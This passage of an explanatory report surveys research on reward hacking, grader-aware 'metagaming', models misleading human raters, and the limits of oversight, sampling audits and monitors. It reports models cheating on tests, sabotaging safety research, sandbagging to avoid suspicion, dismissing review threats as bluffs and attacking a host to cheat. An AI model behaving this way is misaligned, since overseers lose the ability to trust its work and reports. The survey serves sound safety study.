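The models received no reward for their scores on METR's tests, so a model that was planning to get reward and understood this would have gained nothing by cheating. METR treats the cheating as evidence of what the models learned in training, since its tests probably resemble the training tasks. The models may have cheated out of habits that training had rewarded, or because they had learned to think about scores. METR expects similar behaviour wherever training uses a judge instead of a scoring program, with models learning to convince the judge that an answer is good.

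### What cheating taught a model in Anthropic's study

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to use these cheats, and it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats, but not from more complex tasks.

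Another fix, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model could still earn reward by cheating, but what it learned generalised less harmfully. This supports part of Turner's argument, because the effect of a reward depended on how the model understood the behaviour that earned it. Rogero cautions that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and that it has known gaps.

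The spread to sabotage doesn't look like a narrow coding habit, but it isn't clear evidence of planning either, since sabotaging safety research wouldn't obviously earn a coding reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that models trained on shortcuts learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and could then look for weaknesses in other evaluators. The survey describes a progression from exploiting surface features, such as agreeable language, to manipulating judges and finally altering the tools or tests that provide the score. Habits could plausibly develop into thinking about graders in this way, but the survey doesn't test this.

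Some models may not pursue reward itself. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, built to study how cheating emerges. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. In separate experiments that trained models on examples, the tendency to cheat carried over to other problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

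### Models that reason about their graders

Language models often write out their reasoning before acting, which gives researchers some evidence of what the models take into account. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They studied a part of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. They say a model is "metagaming" when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task, like a player in a tabletop game who uses knowledge their character wouldn't have.

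Metagaming increased during this training, in tests of both ability and alignment. The model wrote more about "reward" and searched its surroundings for a grader more often. In one test, metagaming increased even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

But successful cheating remained very rare during this part of training. The researchers also ran some of the tests from the Anthropic study and found no misaligned behaviour. A model can therefore reason more and more about what is rewarded without cheating often or showing the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic found.

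Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test where the model could falsify records, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. The researchers couldn't tell whether the large drop in metagaming in the first test meant that the model had learned to act well for better reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

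The forum post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test. The model has to output a number, and the prompt hints that the grader will reward a different kind of number from the one requested. Late in its capability training, o3 followed the hint more often than it had earlier, and more often than the released version did. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

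Researchers disagree about what this behaviour means. One argues in the comments that such open cheating suggests that the model cares about its reward in the current task, since a model hiding a longer-term aim would be more careful. The post's author replies that "we can't tell what it is". A model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it as protection against being retrained may reason about reward equally often. Another post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, doubts whether OpenAI's published transcripts show metagaming at all.

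Developers have reported related evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* collects several examples from April to June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. A monitor of that model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

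The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is more direct. Anthropic found that the model internally distinguished between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The lower reward indicates that the representation was helping the model score well, not just producing idle remarks about graders.

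### The safety gridworlds again

Poor behaviour with a high score can also have simpler causes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) adapted a set of small grid environments from 2017 so that language models could play them as text. Some of these environments have both an observed reward, which the environment gives, and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. The prompts gave the models the grid and the available moves but didn't mention either score.

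In one environment, a shortcut always lowers the hidden score but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. A reward maximiser that knew these rules would use the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. All four models tested preferred it whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The model wasn't adjusting to the supervisor, although this gap would look like deliberate cheating to someone who saw only the two scores.

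Another misleading result came from a boat race in which boats earn reward by crossing arrow tiles, and the designer wants them to complete laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two squares to collect reward from the same tile. This exploited the reward rule but was a poor way to maximise reward. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 9.43, while a Qwen model that completed laps earned 24.07.

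Good scores could also be misleading. A Qwen model did well on a test of whether it would resist being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it walked onto the square that switched it off because it had mistaken that square for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models directly on the observed reward. The models' observed scores rose, but their hidden scores didn't improve and sometimes fell. The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, saying the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Larger models, different prompts and changes that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. Rewarded habits would form this way even if the models never thought about reward.

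### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

To tell whether a model is acting from habit or thinking about its grader, researchers need to change what it believes the grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), which defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards.

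The researchers taught the model what the grader rewards by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't just copy an example.

A model that learns what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, and follow the preference in order to help them. The researchers therefore made each set of documents describe a conflict, for instance between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model on each version of the conflict and calculated

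gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

where R is how often the model does f. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with leadership. A fixed habit gives a gap near zero.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. Here f is breaking the promise in order to finish the task.

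| Stage of o3's capability training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. So its honesty in this test depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

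The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader conflicted with leadership, users or an invented European law. In some tests, the increase was small or uncertain. The two versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

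To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users or leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of four tests it found that the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They then applied the method to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one test of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a habit of using them can't explain the increase.

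The o3 results come from a single training run, before safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The method doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other aim.

### How firmly the evidence supports each case

Uuk and colleagues' review, published in October 2026, graded studies of several properties that could contribute to a loss of human control. It rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and isn't a probability estimate. The rating rests on only two studies, the one by Denison and colleagues and another in which reasoning models gamed their instructions. The reviewers judged that both supported the concern but used artificial conditions.

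The review searched for studies only up to August 2025, so its grade doesn't reflect the Anthropic study or the 2026 measurements. These considerably strengthen the evidence that frontier models cheat and that some of them take their graders into account. Rogero also describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. But how hard a model works for a high score doesn't show whether it is pursuing the score itself, is trying to complete the task, or has learned to do whatever usually counts as success. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

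For heavily trained models doing coding and agentic tasks, the evidence best fits a model that has learned to think about what will be rewarded. The July experiment gives moderately strong support for this in o3 before safety training, and Anthropic's finding that suppressing the grader representation changes Fable 5's behaviour also supports it. The support is weaker for released models, because safety training changes the behaviour and few outside researchers can study the stages before it. Rewarded habits are enough to explain much of the sycophancy and simpler gaming, including the booking model's lies. None of these studies shows a language model that generally behaves like a planner built to maximise reward, but none rules out that further training could produce one.

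The July experiment also didn't test conversation, the setting that matters most for learning from people's reactions. It changed models' beliefs about an automated code grader, and the paper warns that a chatbot might be more aware of what is rewarded in conversation than in coding. A similar experiment could change a chatbot's beliefs about what its users rate highly, then measure whether it flatters or misleads them more.

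## Why a less capable overseer has trouble detecting it

A chatbot that flatters people out of habit can do as much harm as one that reasons about its ratings, and in both cases someone has to notice the harm before correcting it. Researchers call whoever has this job the overseer, which may be a user, a paid rater, a company's safety team or another AI model. The job is harder when the agent is very capable, but some of the difficulty would exist with any agent, because overseers often rely on the same reactions that the agent has an incentive to change.

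### Ratings that carry no evidence

Suppose the household assistant's maker sees only the scores that owners enter. An eight could come from good service or from manipulation. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives

odds of manipulation after the score = odds before × P(score | manipulated owner) / P(score | well-served owner)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the maker thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant is manipulating a particular owner. If manipulated and well-served owners both give a score of eight on 70 per cent of evenings, the likelihood ratio for an eight is 0.7 / 0.7, or 1, and the estimate stays at 5 per cent. If the two kinds of owner give every score equally often, even a thousand more scores won't change the estimate, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. Interviewing the owner has the same problem, because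 if the assistant has changed her standards, she will sincerely say that she is happy with it.

A ratio of exactly 1 is the extreme case. If manipulated owners entered an eight on 80 per cent of evenings, each eight would multiply the odds by 8/7, and thirty in a row would raise the estimate from 5 to about 74 per cent, assuming the evenings were independent. Suspiciously good ratings can therefore be a warning sign, although an assistant that has simply got better at cooking will also earn more eights. To use this sign, the maker must know how often well-served owners enter an eight, which it can learn only from owners it already knows are well served.

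The maker can detect manipulation more reliably by checking something other than the owner's reaction. Suppose an inspector would find a dirty kitchen in 60 per cent of the homes where the assistant had manipulated the owner into giving an eight, and in 10 per cent of the others. One dirty kitchen has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the estimated probability of manipulation from 5 to 24 per cent. A second, found on an independent visit, raises it to about 65 per cent. This works because the intended task leaves evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's opinion. It works less well for Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist. Old records of his views can show that he has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change was bad for him.

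The conversation itself can also provide evidence. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which of two candidates to hire or which of three funds to invest in. In two of these, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation as it happened and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages.

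Advisers with a hidden goal got their way 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time when a warden warned people about steering, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three scenarios, but in the hiring scenario it was only 19 points and wasn't statistically significant. But when the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often, partly because the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of job candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering.

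This is good evidence that an outside reader can notice pressure that the person under pressure misses. But the test was fairly easy. The researchers had instructed the adviser to pursue its goal, and each conversation lasted about ten turns, which is too short to show wants drifting over months. The adviser also hadn't trained against the warden. If developers rewarded an adviser whenever the warden stayed silent, the adviser would have an incentive to influence the warden too, and the warden's silence would be weaker evidence that the adviser wasn't applying pressure.

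### Seeing the work and misjudging it

The user whose software assistant hid a failed installation couldn't see the error message. Raters can also judge wrongly when they have all the information they need. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how training on human approval affects these mistakes.

The researchers used two small language models of that time. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which,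 and earned more for correct judgements.

After the models were trained, people's approval rate for their work rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the work was hardly any more correct. The people judging it also made more mistakes.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs that people approved, before training | After | All judgements that were mistaken, before training | After |
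|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, with a reward model of human judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, with a reward model of Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people made mistakes 58.5 per cent of the time after training when choosing between two answers, which is worse than guessing at random. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. Most individuals got worse, including 90 per cent of the programmers. The later arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and had more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The later wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed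 the tests that people wrote for them.

Wen and colleagues hadn't told the models to mislead anyone. When they instead rewarded the models for work that was actually correct, correctness improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the models to mislead people. The percentages come from 2024 experiments in which people judged two small models' work under time pressure. Current models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so their percentages will likely differ, but the mistakes they still make may be harder to spot.

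A person's stated preference can also be less firm than it looks. In choice blindness experiments, psychologists ask people to choose between two things, secretly swap them, and ask people to explain their choice. Many people don't notice the swap and explain a choice they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this on the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI answers. Four times for each participant, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked.

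The 50 participants failed to detect 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some people may have noticed more than they reported, since 40 per cent showed some awareness of the swaps.

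The experiment shows that a person's explanation of a rating is a weak check on the rating. It doesn't imply that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, because the experimenter made the swaps, and ordinary labelling records the original choice. Wu also cites earlier research in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote, so a false record of what someone wants can change what they want.

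Wu then corrupted the training labels of two reward models to see whether a developer would notice. Reversing a tenth of the labels at random lowered the standard measure of accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers did not halve until Wu had reversed about a sixth of the labels for the smaller model and a third for the larger one. When half the labels were wrong, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking at random. The scores of the picked answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

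Replacing the human raters with language models brings different weaknesses. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. When openly pressured to change its choice, however, the typical model did so about 91 per cent of the time.

### Checking without redoing the work

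An overseer can check a task without being able to do it. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut keys. If the overseer can check enough of an agent's claims this way, the gap in ability matters much less.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person with limited time can rely on such checks. The model makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them one at a time. The person rejects the claim if a check fails, and accepts it once the evidence from passed checks crosses a threshold set in advance. The method requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers.

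Checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers, shows how this works. Multiplying them by hand takes very long. A well-known shortcut tests the claimed product against a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less arithmetic and misses a wrong product at most half the time. If the person makes k such checks and carries out each one correctly with probability q, then, leaving aside slips that happen to hide an error,

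chance of accepting a wrong product ≤ (1/2)^k

chance of accepting a right product ≥ q^k

With five checks and q equal to 0.98, the reviewer accepts a wrong product at most about 3 per cent of the time and a right one at least 90 per cent of the time. Ten checks cut the first figure to 0.1 per cent, but they also cut the second to 82 per cent because the reviewer has more chances to make a mistake. The reviewer therefore has to balance the two errors, and one who is tired or inexperienced can do fewer checks before rejecting too many right products.

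The method covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and only where someone can establish how likely a check is to expose an error. That includes much of what a misleading agent might misreport, such as whether a booking exists or a schedule has conflicts, but not whether an assistant has changed its owner for the better. The guarantee also rests on mathematics rather than trials with people. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a second language model acted as the checker, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for only some pairs of models.

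Another way to help a weak overseer is to have two models argue for opposite answers while a judge decides between them. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments with human and AI judges in which these debates produced more accurate verdicts than a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the single adviser was human, many of the judge's errors came from the adviser obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent has a reason to point out. This protection depends on the two debaters really opposing each other. Zhang and colleagues also cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models, with no opponent to challenge them, made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

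Critique requires even less of the overseer, who only has to suggest what might be wrong. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker one commented on the answer, and the strong one revised it. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the weak model solved only 40 per cent alone, but its comments raised the strong model's score from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent. A different pair improved from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on a test of following instructions, but gained only 1.5 points on hard science questions. Some of the gain may come from a second try, since the comparison model didn't revise its answers.

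These results are encouraging for detecting honest mistakes. They are weaker evidence about manipulation, because the strong model in the experiment used the comments to improve its answer and had no incentive to do otherwise. Misleading comments also reduced the benefit, and when the strong model made many attempts at the science questions, the worst comments left its score slightly lower than it was with no critique. The researchers filtered out bad comments before training, but their filter checked whether the revised answer was correct, and an overseer wouldn't know that for a question beyond its ability.

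### A model that reports what the overseer would believe

The overseer could also ask the agent what it has done. An agent that can predict how a misleading scene will look to a person presumably has information about what is really happening, so developers could train it to share that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this training might not get the agent to share it.

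"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a video can show the diamond on its pedestal even when the camera no longer shows the real room. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent what happened to the camera. The AI's developers therefore add a "reporter", which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

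Training the reporter requires correct answers, and people can supply these only for scenes they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in all such scenes. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the scene into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. If the diamond is gone but the video looks fine, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

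Human error can make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 10 wrong. A perfect direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, including the mistakes. Training rewards matching the labels, so the simulator scores higher. If people make no mistakes, the two score the same, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

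The same thing could happen with a person's values in place of a diamond. Suppose the household assistant's maker trains it to report whether each day went as its owner would have wanted, using the owner's answers as labels. If the assistant has lowered her standards, she sincerely answers yes on days when the kitchen stayed dirty. An assistant that learns to match her answers is predicting what she will say, so the maker learns nothing from its reports beyond what her ratings already showed.

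More cameras and more careful viewers would help, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats this as an unstable solution if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI itself. Researchers have also proposed changes to training that would favour the direct translator. For example, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that gets this reward without being more truthful. It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible.

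These arguments concern the worst case. The 2021 report rejects a training method if there is any plausible situation in which it would fail. That is a sensible standard for a system nobody can check, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a human simulator. Translating may turn out to be simpler for a network to learn than simulating a human.

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal state without training the model to describe it. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in a network's internal activity. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, a probe separated good from bad outputs almost perfectly. On Wen and colleagues' own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is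 that their model had no internal record that its answer was wrong.

### Harm that is rare or selective

Everything so far concerns a single case that the overseer examines. A company with millions of users examines only a sample of conversations, and most of these may be harmless. Let v be the share of conversations in which the model manipulates someone, r the chance that a reviewer who reads such a conversation recognises it, and n the number of conversations in the sample. The chance of missing every case is

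(1 − v × r)^n

Suppose v is 2 per cent, the share of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues' therapy model learned to single out. The table shows how the result depends on the reviewer.

| Chance of recognising a case (r) | All cases missed in a sample of 100 | All cases missed in a sample of 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 13% | Practically never | 149 |
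| 20% | 67% | 2% | 748 |
| 1% | 98% | 82% | About 15,000 |
| 0% | Always | Always | No sample is large enough |

Reading more conversations solves the problem in the first two rows with modest extra effort, but it does not help in the last row. A reviewer who judges conversations by whether the user seemed pleased may be close to the case in that row.

The formula gives the chance of finding a first case, not of finding out how a model causes harm. An r of 20 per cent could mean that a reviewer has a one-in-five chance of recognising each case, or that one case in five is blatant and nobody would ever recognise the rest. The company finds its first case equally quickly either way, but in the second situation it could fix the blatant kind, find nothing in later audits, and leave four-fifths of the harm in place.

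Overseers can improve their chances of detecting manipulation by sampling only users who seem vulnerable. If the model manipulates 20 per cent of that group, a reviewer who recognises a manipulative conversation 20 per cent of the time (r) has a less than 2 per cent chance of missing every case in a sample of 100. Overseers can also use AI models as reviewers, as Anthropic did in its study of Claude conversations. The most common kind of severe case in that study appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, so even a perfect reviewer of 100 random conversations would have had a 93 per cent chance of finding none.

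False alarms also matter more when manipulation is rare. In the warden experiment, warnings prevented about 35 bad decisions for every 100 conversations with a manipulative adviser, and spoiled 8.6 good ones for every 100 with an honest adviser. If both errors are equally bad, the warnings do more good than harm only when more than about a fifth of advisers are manipulative. If 2 per cent were manipulative, the warnings would prevent 7 bad decisions and spoil 84 good ones in a thousand conversations. Those figures overstate the harm, because some of the changed decisions were reasonable. In a scenario about giving a coding assistant access to files, for example, users with a warden usually offered narrower access instead of refusing. Even so, a warden for everyday use would have to raise far fewer false alarms than the one in the study.

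The calculation also assumes that the reviewed conversations resemble ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Suppose a model manipulates 2 per cent of real users but only 0.1 per cent of the simulated users in a test. Even a perfect reviewer would then have a 90 per cent chance of finding no manipulation in 100 test conversations, compared with 13 per cent in 100 real ones. A model can also pass because the tests lack the people or topics that bring out the behaviour, as with the therapy model and the GPT-4o update. Sampling real conversations after release avoids both problems, but by then some users have already been harmed.

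### How a gap in ability changes the odds

In the audit formula, a more capable agent may lower r. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly an overseer's chances of success fall as the capability gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena scores, which they used as a measure of general ability.

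| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success against a model 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Helps both sides, and the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that a model has planted in a program | Helps the model planting the flaw more | 10.0% |
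| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Helps the overseer but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate appears to be by far the best of the four games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, whereas a player acting at random in the other three would almost never win. If a judge is right 51.7 per cent of the time whichever side is correct, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07, which makes it almost as uninformative as the owner's eight.

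These estimates already assume the overseer has some help. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages helps only if smaller gaps in capability are much easier to handle. For example, with made-up numbers, two stages with a 70 per cent chance of success each would both succeed 49 per cent of the time. That is better than a single stage with a 30 per cent chance, but worse than one with a 60 per cent chance. Engels and colleagues chose the best number of stages for each game before estimating its success rate.

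In three of the four games, however, greater ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, so developers may be able to choose forms of oversight that improve as models do. Even in Backdoor Code, the more capable models succeeded more often because more of the flaws they inserted worked as planned, not because they hid them better.

The percentages are a poor basis for forecasts because the models played assigned roles in simplified games, and in Wargames another language model decided who had won. Chatbot Arena scores are also an awkward measure of general ability here, because they come from people's preferences and may partly reflect skill at pleasing them.

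The warden experiments give a more hopeful result. In 16,212 simulated conversations, capable advisers achieved their hidden goals 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden and 12.3 per cent with one. Wardens much weaker than the adviser still cut the rate by an average of 21.2 percentage points. A warden has an easier job than the overseers in Engels and colleagues' games because it only has to point out that the adviser is pushing the user, who can then slow down and reconsider. It doesn't have to outplay the adviser or know the right decision.

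Evidence on how persuasive AI has become is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments, which falls short of the superhuman persuasion some people fear. Knowing more about the target might make a model more persuasive, but studies disagree. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some advisers a profile of the user's personality and knowledge, and found no significant effect on how often the advisers succeeded. Those profiles came from a short questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that has talked with a user for months.

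Overseers of AI agents often rely on reading what the agent writes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to work out what it is doing and whether it is working as its makers intended. Developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

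In May 2026, AISI warned that oversight could degrade as models improved, in a report that drew on 25 expert interviews. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the report. By December, AISI had results from testing new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

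An overseer has trouble detecting manipulation partly because models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens one of the few sources of evidence about value learning that don't depend on the user's reactions. If a chatbot works out what will please someone and writes down only the pleasing answer, a monitor has only that answer to judge.

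Lindsey's team at Anthropic has responded by shifting towards tools that inspect a model's internal activity. The team previously sought a complete account of how neural networks work, but now favours research that can help safety work immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. These tools directly address the human simulator problem because they don't depend on what the model reports or what the user believes. Anthropic already uses some of them for monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

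## Designs that weaken the incentive, and their limits

If overseers can't reliably catch an agent that manipulates them, designers can try to build one that gains nothing from manipulation. Some designs change how the agent interprets a person's reactions, and others change which reward function it uses to judge its plans or how it collects feedback.

### Reactions as evidence of a fixed goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. The cooperative version, CIRL for short, is an assistance game of the kind that Armstrong and Shah argued about. A hidden parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability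 for each possible value. At every step both players see the state of the world s and choose actions a_H and a_R, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Because θ never changes, the robot cannot change which goal is correct. For a household assistant of this kind, the owner's score of eight out of ten matters only as evidence about θ. If the assistant understood how an addictive game affects her scores, it would have a reason not to suggest one. Suppose she enters an eight on 70 per cent of evenings when the service suits her and on 20 per cent of evenings when it doesn't. Each eight then multiplies the odds that the service suits her by 3.5. If the game makes her enter an eight on 80 per cent of evenings whatever the service, an eight leaves the odds unchanged, and the assistant has lost its best source of information.

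The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. A person working alone would make two paperclips, but the robot might then conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for such hints, because it assumes that people act as if no robot were learning from them.

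Everitt and colleagues call the broader approach direct learning. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the intended reward function from whatever data the user provides. Its only instrumental goal for that data is to make it more informative, provided that the data does not affect the world directly, carries no information about how the world works, and does not itself count towards the reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user's correction goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of data, the agent would not learn from it.

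This good behaviour depends on the likelihood function, which gives the probability of each reaction for each goal the person might have. The agent can't learn this function from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. A common choice assumes that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, which doesn't describe an owner whose scores depend on a game. An assistant that didn't allow for the game would conclude that three eights in a row multiply the odds of good service by about 43, when they are no evidence of it. If engineers then trained a separate planner against this mistaken rule, the planner could learn to use the game to produce eights, which is the kind of rigging Shah described.

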